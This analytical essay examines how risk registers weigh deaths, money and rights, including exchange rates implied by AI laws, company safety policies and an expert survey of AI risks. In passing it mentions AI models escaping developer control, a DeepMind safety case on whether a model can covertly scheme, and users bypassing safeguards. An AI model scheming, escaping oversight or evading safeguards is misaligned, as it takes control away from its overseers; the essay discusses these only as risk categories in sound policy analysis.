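An owner who isn't sure how bad an event would be can spread probabilities over the severity levels instead of picking one. In the expert survey on AI risks behind MIT FutureTech's chart *Severity × Likelihood*, each expert divided 100% among five severity levels for each risk. The chart plots the average level, on a scale of 1 to 5, against the combined probability of the top three levels.

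Risk A in the table is the chart's worked example. Risk B is invented, and so are the death tolls, which show what can happen when the levels are far apart.

| Level (assumed deaths) | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (0) | 20% | 0% |
| Minor (0) | 30% | 10% |
| Substantial (30) | 30% | 80% |
| Severe (10,000) | 15% | 10% |
| Catastrophic (1 million) | 5% | 0% |
| Average level | 2.55 | 3.00 |
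| Chance of substantial harm or worse | 50% | 90% |
| Expected deaths | 51,509 | 1,024 |

Risk A has 50 times as many expected deaths as Risk B, although Risk B looks worse on both axes. The catastrophic level supplies 97% of Risk A's total (50,000 of 51,509). Moving one more percentage point of Risk A's probability from negligible to catastrophic would add 10,000 expected deaths but raise its average level only from 2.55 to 2.59.

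Averaging the levels is misleading because it counts each step up the scale as the same amount of extra harm. On a logarithmic scale, the average level corresponds to the geometric mean of the harms, which can be far below the ordinary mean. Suppose the levels stand for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, and an event is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 5. The average level is 3, or 1,000 deaths, but the expected number of deaths is about 50,000. A panel makes the same mistake if it averages its members' scores when one member expects a catastrophe and the rest don't.

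The chart's likelihood axis doesn't have this problem, because probabilities can be added. The owner should convert each severity level into an amount of harm before averaging, and state how much of the result comes from the top level.

### Mean, maximum or weighted sum

The same arithmetic causes trouble when a register combines different kinds of harm. Suppose one event scores 5 for deaths and 0 for four other kinds of harm, and another scores 2 for all five. The first has a mean of 1 and a maximum of 5, while the second has 2 for both. The second event therefore ranks higher if the register uses the mean, but lower if it uses the maximum.

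The UK used the mean in 2015 and has since moved towards the maximum, although the UK Government's 2026 guide doesn't give a formula.

A plain mean implicitly weights each kind of harm by the number of scores it gets. In the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015), deaths and illness were two of the five scores, so physical harm to people made up 40% of the total. Only one of the current register's seven dimensions is human welfare, so a plain mean would give it 14%. Splitting a dimension in two, or adding a new one, changes the weight of every other harm.

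Using the maximum score is defensible if each level is about five times as bad as the one below, because the largest harm then usually makes up most of the total. Even if all seven dimensions had the same score, the total would be seven times any one of them, which is only slightly more than one level higher. But this works only if a given level is equally bad in every dimension, and somebody has to decide that. The maximum also stays the same if a safety measure prevents every harm except the largest.

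### Swing weighting

A weighted sum makes the judgements explicit. In the additive model, the total harm is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the amount of harm of kind *i*, as a fraction of the worst amount on the register, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Decision analysts often set them by swing weighting, which asks about specific amounts of harm instead of asking how important deaths are compared with money.

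Suppose the register has three entries: the £300 million bank fraud, the hospital malfunction that kills 12 patients and costs £20 million, and an error that stops 20,000 people's benefits for three months and costs £10 million to correct.

1. The owner writes down the worst amount of each harm on the register, which is 12 deaths, £300 million and 20,000 people without benefits.
2. They imagine one event that does all of this, and choose the harm they would most want to remove. Suppose they choose the £300 million. Removing it scores 100 points.
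3. They score the other removals against that one. Suppose they give 50 points for the 12 deaths and 40 for the stopped benefits.
4. They divide by the total of 190 points, which gives weights of 0.53 for money, 0.26 for deaths and 0.21 for benefits.
5. They work out *V* for each entry and multiply it by the entry's probability.

| Entry | Total harm | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
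| Bank fraud | 0.53 | 40% | 0.21 |
| Hospital malfunction | 0.30 | 10% | 0.03 |
| Benefits error | 0.23 | 50% | 0.11 |

The points also imply a monetary value for each harm. If preventing the £300 million loss is worth 100 points, preventing the 12 deaths is worth £150 million, or £12.5 million each, and preventing the stopped benefits is worth £6,000 per person. An owner who finds either figure absurd should go back to step 3.

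The weights are valid only for those amounts. Suppose someone adds a harm that would kill 1,200 people to a register where the worst amount was 12 deaths. If the owner keeps the old weight of 0.26, each death counts for £125,000, a hundredth of its previous value. This mistake is easy to make because "deaths: 26%" looks like a general statement about the importance of life.

Answers to these questions can also depend on how the owner lists the harms. In experiments published in 1988, Martin Weber and colleagues found that people gave a factor more weight in total when the researchers split it into parts. The additive model also assumes that the harms don't interact. But stopping 20,000 people's benefits by mistake is much worse if the appeal courts are closed at the same time, and adding a score for each harm would leave out the extra harm. The owner can deal with this by describing the two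 together as one harm.

### The Swiss price list

Switzerland puts a price on every kind of harm in its national risk analysis. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) has 12 damage indicators covering individuals, the environment, the economy and society. Experts estimate the damage in workshops of 6 to 25 people. For most indicators, they first write down their own estimates, and then those with the lowest and highest estimates start the discussion. The office converts the results into Swiss francs and adds them up.

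Eight of the indicators are quantities with a price per unit. A death is priced at CHF 7.4 million, a life-threatening injury at CHF 500,000, and a square kilometre of damaged ecosystem at CHF 330,000 a year. A day without drinking water is priced at CHF 500 per person, a day without electricity at CHF 50, and a day without postal services at CHF 5. The office admits there is "no scientific basis" for the tenfold steps between the last three.

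The other four indicators are violation of Swiss territory, damage to cultural heritage, damage to the country's reputation, and loss of public confidence in government. For each indicator, experts match the event to one of up to eight described classes, and the office values the harm at the average financial loss in the same class. For loss of confidence, the lowest class is a few days of critical reporting, valued at CHF 27 million, and the highest is a lasting and perhaps irreversible loss in which vigilante groups might form, valued at CHF 87 billion.

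These four can far outweigh everything else. Suppose the hospital malfunction happened in Switzerland, killed 12 people, injured 360, left 200,000 without normal medical care for three days, and led to several weeks of large demonstrations.

| Harm | Amount | Price per unit (CHF) | Total (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12 | 7.4 million | 89 |
| Serious injuries | 60 | 50,000 | 3 |
| Minor injuries | 300 | 1,500 | 0.5 |
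| Interrupted medical care | 600,000 person-days | 50 | 30 |
| Lost confidence in government | Class 4 of 8 | 870 million | 870 |
| All harms | | | 992 |

Lost confidence makes up 88% of the total. If the experts expected shorter, isolated demonstrations, they would choose class 3, valued at CHF 270 million, and the total would fall by 60%. That reduction equals the value assigned to 81 deaths. Its size depends on the order in which someone listed the descriptions, because nobody asked the Swiss what they would pay to avoid large demonstrations.

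The top class also has a fixed value, however bad the event. The occupation of a significant part of Switzerland is valued at CHF 87 billion, even if it lasts for a century. That is the same value as about 11,800 deaths, and only about a tenth of a year's national output.

The Swiss method is better than averaging scores. Its class boundaries have the same value for every indicator, so a given class is equally bad whichever indicator is used, and critics can see each price and dispute it. The office warns that the prices may greatly affect the totals and need regular checks. Swissinfo reported that a pandemic and an electricity shortage ranked highest in the latest results.

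The Swiss totals aren't enough to compare every pair of AI risks, though. The office considers the likelihood of malicious events too hard to estimate, so it gives each one a plausibility index from 1 to 5 instead. It puts these events on a separate diagram and says that the index can't be compared with the frequencies of other events. A register using this method could therefore compare the damage from an AI-enabled attack with the damage from an AI malfunction, but it couldn't rank the two risks together.

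### The Dutch criteria

The Dutch government has weighed several criteria together since its 2007 security strategy, as Pruyt and Wijnmalen describe in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (2010). The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts (ANV), a group of public bodies and research institutes, now does this work. ANV's scoring guide, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), divides six national interests into 18 criteria, each scored from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). The criteria include deaths, costs, and damage to the democratic constitutional system and to international human-rights norms.

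At the top level, the Dutch approach largely avoids weighing one interest against another. In ANV's *National Risk Assessment* (2019), a risk is potentially disruptive if it seriously affects at least one of the six interests. The analysts discuss impact separately for each interest and deliberately keep it apart from likelihood.

The weights are in the rules for each criterion. Losing the use of 100–1,000 square kilometres of land for one to six months scores C. The score rises to D if the population density is above 1,000 people per square kilometre and falls to B if it is below 250. A breach of computer networks scores one level higher if the attacker has an ideological or geopolitical aim. The same breach by an AI agent with no such aim would score one level lower, although it might cause identical further damage, which other criteria cover.

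Adding up the Dutch letter scores to get a single total can be misleading, because harms with more criteria count for more. If each criterion had equal weight, the five for the international legal order would make up 28% of the total, while deaths and the natural environment, with one criterion each, would make up 6% each.

### Harms without a price

Psychological harm is easier to measure than the loss of rights or of democracy, because much of it is illness. Suppose an AI companion app leaves 10,000 users depressed for a year, lowering their quality of life by 0.4. They lose 4,000 quality-adjusted life-years, worth £280 million at the Green Book's £70,000 each. The Swiss method also counts mental illness, but it grades casualties by the treatment they need. People treated as outpatients would apparently be "minor" casualties at CHF 1,500 each, or CHF 15 million for all 10,000. That is probably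 far too low, since depression can severely reduce someone's quality of life for a year without putting them in hospital.

Public fear is harder to place on a common scale. A count of frightened people does not measure how frightened they are or for how long. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* shows that the UK's 2019 assessment put 41–200 deaths at the same level as hundreds of thousands of citizens "feeling more vulnerable". The academy, which reviewed the method for the government, reports that some people likened the process to "comparing apples and oranges".

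There isn't even a rough unit for measuring harm to rights or democracy. The UK's 2026 register has a new entry on threats to democracy, but none of the register's seven dimensions measures harm to democracy or rights directly, so the entry's score has to come from other harms, such as lost security or public outrage.

Some philosophers think the nature of the harms explains why they lack a common unit. Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. Suppose an AI system wrongly puts 10,000 people under surveillance for a year, and a software failure costs £50 million. Someone might think neither is worse. If the two were equally bad, raising the cost of the failure to £51 million would make it worse than the surveillance. If the person still thinks neither is worse, the two were not equally bad, so £50 million is not the monetary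 equivalent of the surveillance.

One reply is that the person doesn't know which is worse. Another is that "worse" is vague, like "bald". Both are plausible, but the difference matters little for a register, because its owner can't defend one exact figure either way.

Raz also argued that certain goods depend by their nature on people refusing some trades. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum has misunderstood friendship. Votes are similar, since a democracy forbids people to sell them, and surveying people on how much money they would accept for their vote would miss the point of having one. This is a good argument against using market-style prices for rights, but it doesn't show how much a government should spend on protecting them.

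Ruth Chang argues that two things can be compared even when they have no common unit. Nobody has a unit for both democracy and money, but a military coup is clearly worse than the loss of £1. When the comparison is close, Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal.

### Taboo trade-offs

Many people object even to considering a trade between money and something they hold sacred. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such a trade a taboo trade-off. In a 2000 study by Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator for saving the boy after long thought than for saving him at once. When the administrator had to choose which of two boys to save, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off,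 participants respected the administrator more for thinking it over.

The owner of a public register therefore has a reason to hide the trade-offs, and five-level scores hide them well. Few people object to a table that puts both 100 deaths and £500 million at level 3, but many would object to a stated price of £5 million per death. Saying what else the money would pay for may help. If £20 million spent on preventing wrongful arrests would otherwise pay for ambulances, the choice is closer to a tragic trade-off than a taboo one.

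Tetlock's results show how people react to a trade, not whether the trade is wrong. The argument for pricing lives, that a budget implies a price whether or not anyone states it, applies here too. If the benefits error is sure to happen, and an owner ranks it above a sure loss of £20 million and below a sure loss of £300 million, they have valued the harm at between £1,000 and £15,000 per person, including the £10 million for putting it right. Raz could answer that choosing one thing over another doesn't always mean judging it better. That is fair for a single choice. But over many entries, an owner who pays £15,000 to spare one person a wrongful decision and refuses to pay £1,000 to spare another could protect more people with the same money.

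The defence shows that a ranking implies only limits on the price, not a single figure, but limits may be all the owner needs. Suppose the owner won't name a price for wrongly stopping someone's benefits but is sure that it lies between £2,000 and £10,000. The error's expected harm is then between £25 million and £105 million. With the owner's other values unchanged, the expected harm is £17 million for the hospital malfunction and £120 million for the fraud. The benefits error ranks second at every price in the range, so a fivefold disagreement about the price doesn't change the order. When ranges overlap, the owner can report that the two entries are on a par and explain which judgement would separate them.

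### Thresholds and vetoes

Giving rights absolute priority over money in a register would go too far. Any loss of rights would rank above any loss of money, so a one-in-a-million chance of a single wrongful arrest would rank above a £1 billion fraud that was certain to happen, and no resources would be left to prevent the fraud.

A threshold limits the priority to serious cases, such as the wrongful detention of 1,000 people or more. But then going from 999 people to 1,000 is enough to give a risk priority, and an owner could avoid the rule by splitting entries, as with a cut-off for small probabilities. These problems matter less if crossing the threshold triggers something modest, such as a review by senior officials, instead of first claim on the budget. Under the Dutch test, which works roughly this way, a serious effect on one interest is enough to make a risk count as potentially disruptive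 but doesn't decide its rank.

Another kind of veto blocks a comparison instead of deciding it. In the ELECTRE methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one option outranks another if enough of the weighted criteria favour it and no single criterion counts too strongly against it. Suppose the fraud scores 4 for money and 0 for rights, the benefits error scores 1 for money and 4 for rights, and a difference of three or more levels triggers a veto. The method then leaves the two entries unranked relative to each other, whatever the weights, because each is vetoed on one criterion.

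Using a veto to leave two entries unranked is a sensible middle course for a few close and serious cases, because it stops a large financial loss from outweighing a loss of rights without anyone noticing. Whoever sets the budget still has to decide between the two entries. If vetoes are common, most of the register will be unranked, and people will have to compare the entries in a meeting with no stated rule.

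### Vulnerable victims

One reason to give more weight to harm that falls on vulnerable people is that the same loss often hurts them more. With the Green Book's income weights, the £300 million fraud would count as about £740 million if all its victims were on half the median income, and about £120 million if they were all on twice the median. These weights suit small losses best, so the owner should describe separately the harm to anyone who loses their home or life savings.

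The second reason is moral. Prioritarians think a harm matters more if the victim is already badly off, even if the victim suffers no more from it than anyone else would. That view is reasonable, but it is hard to turn into a number, and for deaths it would mean officially counting some people's lives for more than others'. An owner who applies both kinds of weight also has to avoid counting the same extra suffering twice.

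Registers have paid little attention to either reason. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the UK's 2019 assessment gave very limited consideration to disproportionate effects on particular groups. It also points out that different groups are vulnerable to different risks, with older men at particular risk in major fires. A fixed list of vulnerable groups would therefore give extra weight to the wrong people for some risks.

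It is better to start by recording who would be harmed, and then work out how large a weight would change the ranking. At the £6,000 per person from the swing weights, the benefits error has an expected harm of £65 million. To overtake the fraud's £120 million, the harm to each claimant would have to count 1.9 times as much. An owner who would never set the weight that high can leave it out. If the owner might, they should also check who the fraud's victims are, because criminals who clone voices may well target people who are old or alone.

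## AI severity scales and the exchange rates they imply

If a severity scale puts 1,000 deaths and a £10 billion loss at the same level, it implies an exchange rate of £10 million per death. AI laws, company safety policies and expert surveys all contain such pairs, and their implied rates range from about $100,000 to about $100 million per death, a factor of about 1,000. By comparison, the official US value of a statistical life ($14.2 million) is about five times the British figure for a death at work (about $2.9 million).

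### What "or" commits a scale to

New York's RAISE Act regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a harm is catastrophic under the Act if a single incident kills or severely injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives an implied exchange rate of $20 million per death.

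Legislators may have chosen each number separately, as the point at which an incident deserves the state's attention, without meaning that the two harms are equally bad. A hospital could similarly tell staff to report any error that kills a patient or exposes 10,000 medical records, without thinking that one death is as bad as 10,000 leaked records.

The thresholds count deaths and property damage separately, which is one sign that they are only triggers. An incident that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither threshold. But if 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage were equivalent, that incident would be 1.8 times as bad as one that only just reached a threshold (45/50 + 900/1,000).

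A trigger works well enough in a law that only has to determine which incidents count. But if the two thresholds aren't equivalent, the incidents above them may not be equally bad, and a "probability of catastrophic harm" mixes unlike events. A register owner who scores both harms as 5 and multiplies by likelihood is treating them as equally severe, even if the scale's designers didn't intend that exchange rate.

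### Laws and company policies

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same thresholds as the RAISE Act: 50 people and $1 billion. It covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion. Halving the number of people doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million per person, although the aim was probably to match California rather than to put a higher value on life.

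Both laws count serious injuries together with deaths, so their implied rate for a serious injury is also $20 million. The Department for Transport values a serious road injury at 11% of a death. Counting the two equally is harmless in a trigger, but a severity scale with the same wording would rate 51 serious injuries as highly as 51 deaths.

Company policies are vaguer. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar examples of a catastrophe. Equating 1,000 deaths with $100 billion of damage implies $100 million per death, but the wording allows values from about $11 million ($100 billion for 9,000 deaths) to $900 million ($900 billion for 1,000 deaths). xAI's August 2025 framework was more exact,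 specifying more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Companies revise these policies often, so the figures apply only to the versions named here.

Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" when it argued that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. The outside reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion of economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this on the RAISE Act and on a scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, whose severe level covers 101–1,000 deaths or billions of pounds. This was a reasonable way to proceed with the review, but it shows how an exchange rate between deaths and money can pass from one document to the next without anyone choosing that rate deliberately.

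The table adds the UK's National Risk Register and two scales made for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides six Harm Severity Levels for people assessing an AI system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a five-level scale to survey experts.

| Source | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
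|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| UK register, top of level 1 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million ($1.6 million) |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 1 to 3.5 million | $10 million to $35 trillion | $10 million |
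| xAI (August 2025) | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| UK register, top of level 4 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million ($13 million) |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI (April 2025) and Anthropic (2023) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |

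The UK register's exchange rate doubles at each level, from £1.25 million per death to £2.5 million, £5 million and £10 million, because the limit for money rises tenfold while the limit for deaths rises fivefold. If money losses count in proportion to their size, this amounts to counting an event that kills *d* people as *d*^1.43 separate deaths. That is catastrophe aversion, though officials probably just wanted round numbers for money.

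### The Harm Severity Levels

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and spaceflight, breaks an accident into a chain of steps and estimates how likely each step is. A workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues adapts it to AI. Assessors describe how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm, then give each scenario a Harm Severity Level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

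The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The upper limit of level *n* is

*F*(8) × *F*(9) × … × *F*(*n* + 7), rounded,

where *F*(8) is 21 and the next four numbers are 34, 55, 89 and 144. Level 1 therefore ends at about 20 deaths, level 2 at 700 (21 × 34 = 714), level 3 at 40,000, level 4 at 3.5 million and level 5 at 500 million. Each limit is also where the next level starts. For level 6, the formula gives 117 billion deaths, more than 14 times the number of people alive.

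Wisakanto and colleagues argue that the steps should get larger because AI harms can cascade from local incidents to global ones. They chose the starting point to give levels of a practical size. Fibonacci numbers have no connection to AI accidents, so round numbers would have worked as well. The large steps also make the scale coarse for the most severe harms, since level 5 covers 3.5 million to 500 million deaths.

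Wisakanto and colleagues then converted the deaths into "isolevels", meaning equally severe amounts of other harms. This exchange rate is intentional, unlike those in the two laws.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death | People out of work for at least a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
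| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 | Most people can't earn enough to live |

At most levels, one death counts as much as about 300 people losing their work for a year or more. This implies a value of about $33,000 per lost job, which is not absurd. The level 5 figure of 15,000 lost jobs must be a mistake, because it is lower than the level 3 figure and the usual ratio would give about a billion.

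The $40 billion at level 4 is probably missing a zero. With $400 billion, the rate would be $10 million again. The original table supports this reading because it lists Hurricane Katrina at level 3, and Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, which is more than $40 billion but less than $400 billion.

The low money threshold at Level 6 may be deliberate. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would come to $5 quadrillion, or about 40 years of world output, which would be too high to be a useful threshold for money losses. A lower figure is sensible, but it means the exchange rate between deaths and money can't stay constant up to the top of the scale.

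The slips can change an assessment. Suppose an AI failure cuts off power supplies at a cost of $100 billion, and its likelihood is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. With the printed threshold, the harm level and the risk level are both 4, but with the extra zero they fall to 3 and 2. The workbook's summary shows the highest risk level from any scenario, so a single wrong threshold could determine the headline result. An assessor who took the table literally would also give the same "extreme" rating to an AI system that put 50,000 people out of work and one that killed 3.5 million.

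### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran the survey behind MIT FutureTech's chart of AI risks. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only those they had expertise in, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts.

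For each risk, the experts estimated how likely the harm it caused by 2030 was to fall at each severity level. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. The top level, catastrophic harm, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion of financial loss, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy.

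Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
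| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Pragmatic measures lowered the expected severity of every risk. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more. The experts may have imagined quite different measures, because the survey's description of them was deliberately vague.

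The ranking is less firm than the percentages make it look. The mean severities of the top five risks are all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. Every expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most, including any outside their expertise. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by these picks but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more prominent in people's minds, or that the severity scale may leave out things the experts care about.

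Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap and would probably occur together. The experts specialise in AI risks, and some volunteered for the survey, so they may worry more than other experts do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues reasonably say that the different definitions make the results hard to compare.

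The scale had no column for harm to AI systems themselves or to animals, although AI welfare was one of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One expert put the chance that the risk is "nothing" at over 99.999%, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. No answer on a five-level scale could express that view. The researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean that it doesn't matter.

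### How the money threshold could drive the result

A loss of $100 billion is about 0.08% of a year's world output, or $12.50 per person. It equals about 7,000 deaths at the US value of a statistical life and about 34,000 at HSE's value. To match a million deaths, the money threshold would have to be $14.2 trillion at the US value or $2.9 trillion at HSE's.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They point out that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. "Severe" financial losses still stop at $10 billion, which leaves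 a gap below the new threshold, and one expert asked which level to choose for a loss in that gap.

The higher threshold doesn't solve the problem if experts add up losses over the five years. Some apparently did, because their comments put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over the period. They wrote that cyberattacks and AI scams had already passed that level. An expert who reasons this way could give either risk a very high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

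Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be "catastrophic", even if society as a whole was flourishing. On the survey's scale, that loss is as bad as a million deaths, so one engineer's year without work is equivalent to one death. On the Harm Severity Levels, a million people out of work is level 3, the same level as 700 deaths.

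Suppose experts think a risk has a 2% chance of killing more than a million people and a 15% chance of costing at least $100 billion. If either outcome counts as a catastrophe, they should put the chance of catastrophe between 15% and 17%, depending on how far the two outcomes overlap. A reader who thinks "catastrophe" means only more than a million deaths would overestimate the chance of those deaths about eightfold.

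Nobody can tell how much of this happened, because the experts gave a single set of probabilities covering all ten kinds of harm on the scale. Money probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, since weapons and dangerous capabilities are near the top, as they would be if the experts were thinking mainly about deaths. Asking about deaths and money separately would have shown how much each contributed.

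The ambiguity weakens one of the study's main conclusions. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is surely right if catastrophe means a million deaths, but much less clear if it means $100 billion in damage, since a single hurricane has cost more than that.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

A developer or regulator also has to decide how much risk is too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies and governments on setting these thresholds. It covers discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks,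 because Raman and colleagues think company policies focus too much on single catastrophic events.

Raman and colleagues mainly advise leaving a margin of safety. They say developers should set the limit at roughly a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning more than a detectable one, instead of waiting until the risk is severe. Tests can miss a model's capabilities, and users can bypass its safeguards or remove them by further training. They therefore think some thresholds should ignore safeguards. For a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, they suggest a limit well below human expert ability, perhaps halfway.

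Raman and colleagues also recommend running a larger trial when a test result's confidence interval overlaps the threshold. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not raise novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. If a trial finds an increase of 6 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 11, the model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if it uses the upper end of the interval.

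The choice of baseline matters too. A developer might compare a new model only with models that are already available, and release it if the extra risk is small. If each release raised the risk by 10%, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6, even though each increase looked acceptable. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, particularly for downloadable models, because developers can't withdraw them.

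This is sound advice, but it doesn't provide an exchange rate. Raman and colleagues deliberately avoid drawing red lines or recommending a standard severity scale. They find Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook promising but aren't ready to recommend any framework on its own. Two companies could therefore follow the same advice and stop at very different points. "Severe" alone covers more than 100 deaths in the DeepMind review, 700 to 40,000 in the Harm Severity Levels, and 100 to a million in the expert survey.

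Raman and colleagues want governments to set the acceptable level of harm to society and developers to stay below it. Governments should set the level because a developer that chooses its own exchange rate has an interest in the result. A margin of safety could also allow for some disagreement about the rate. Cutting the tolerated harm to a tenth would more than cover the fivefold gap between the values the US and Britain assign to a death, but not the thousandfold range among AI scales.

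### Which inconsistencies matter

The table compares the $100 billion power failure, counting only the money, with an event that kills 7,000 people.

| Scale | $100 billion power failure | 7,000 deaths | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Level 5 | Level 5 | Neither |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, as printed | Level 4 | Level 3 | Power failure |
| Wisakanto and colleagues, with $400 billion at level 4 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Neither |
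| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | Severe | Power failure |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Probably below the threshold | Severe | Deaths |

The order of these two events depends on the rate because their break-even value, about $14 million per death, is well inside the disputed range. The bank fraud and the hospital malfunction, however, tie at £100 million per death, so the fraud ranks first at every rate in the earlier table, assuming OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording means about $100 million (£77 million) per death. A register owner should work out the break-even value for the entries being compared before arguing about what a death is worth.

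Whether a legal trigger is set at 50 or 100 deaths matters little for planning, because the choice affects only incidents with death tolls between those numbers. A loss-of-control disaster that killed thousands would be far above both.

Whether a scale counts single incidents or accumulated losses matters much more than its rate per death. Criminals who use cloned voices might steal $20 billion a year, a few thousand dollars at a time. No single theft would come near the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws, but after five years the total would reach $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the experts' scale. A regulator would leave this fraud out under the laws' definition but might rank it level with a million deaths under the experts' scale. Changing the rate per death would not fix either mistake. Each scale has to state the period it covers and whether it adds separate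 incidents together.

When a scale is used to rank risks, it is better to choose the exchange rate first and work out the thresholds from it. If the UK kept 1,000 deaths as the limit of level 4 and used HSE's value, the matching money limit would be about £2.3 billion instead of £10 billion. A cyberattack that cost £5 billion and killed nobody would then move from level 4 to level 5 for economic cost. Officials might not want that, and could reasonably decide that deaths should count for more than HSE's figure in a national emergency, but they would then have to say how much more.

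## Weighting AI incidents that have already happened

Nobody has to estimate the likelihood of AI harms that have already happened. To rank them, though, someone still has to decide how to weigh deaths, financial losses and rights violations against each other, what counts as one incident, and how much of the harm the AI caused.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. Breaches of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, also count as harm. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard.

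The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), defines a "serious incident" more narrowly. An injury counts only if it is serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible. But an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts whatever its size. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object that a developer can't apply this test until someone has listed all those obligations and worked out how a breach of each would show up in the developer's data.

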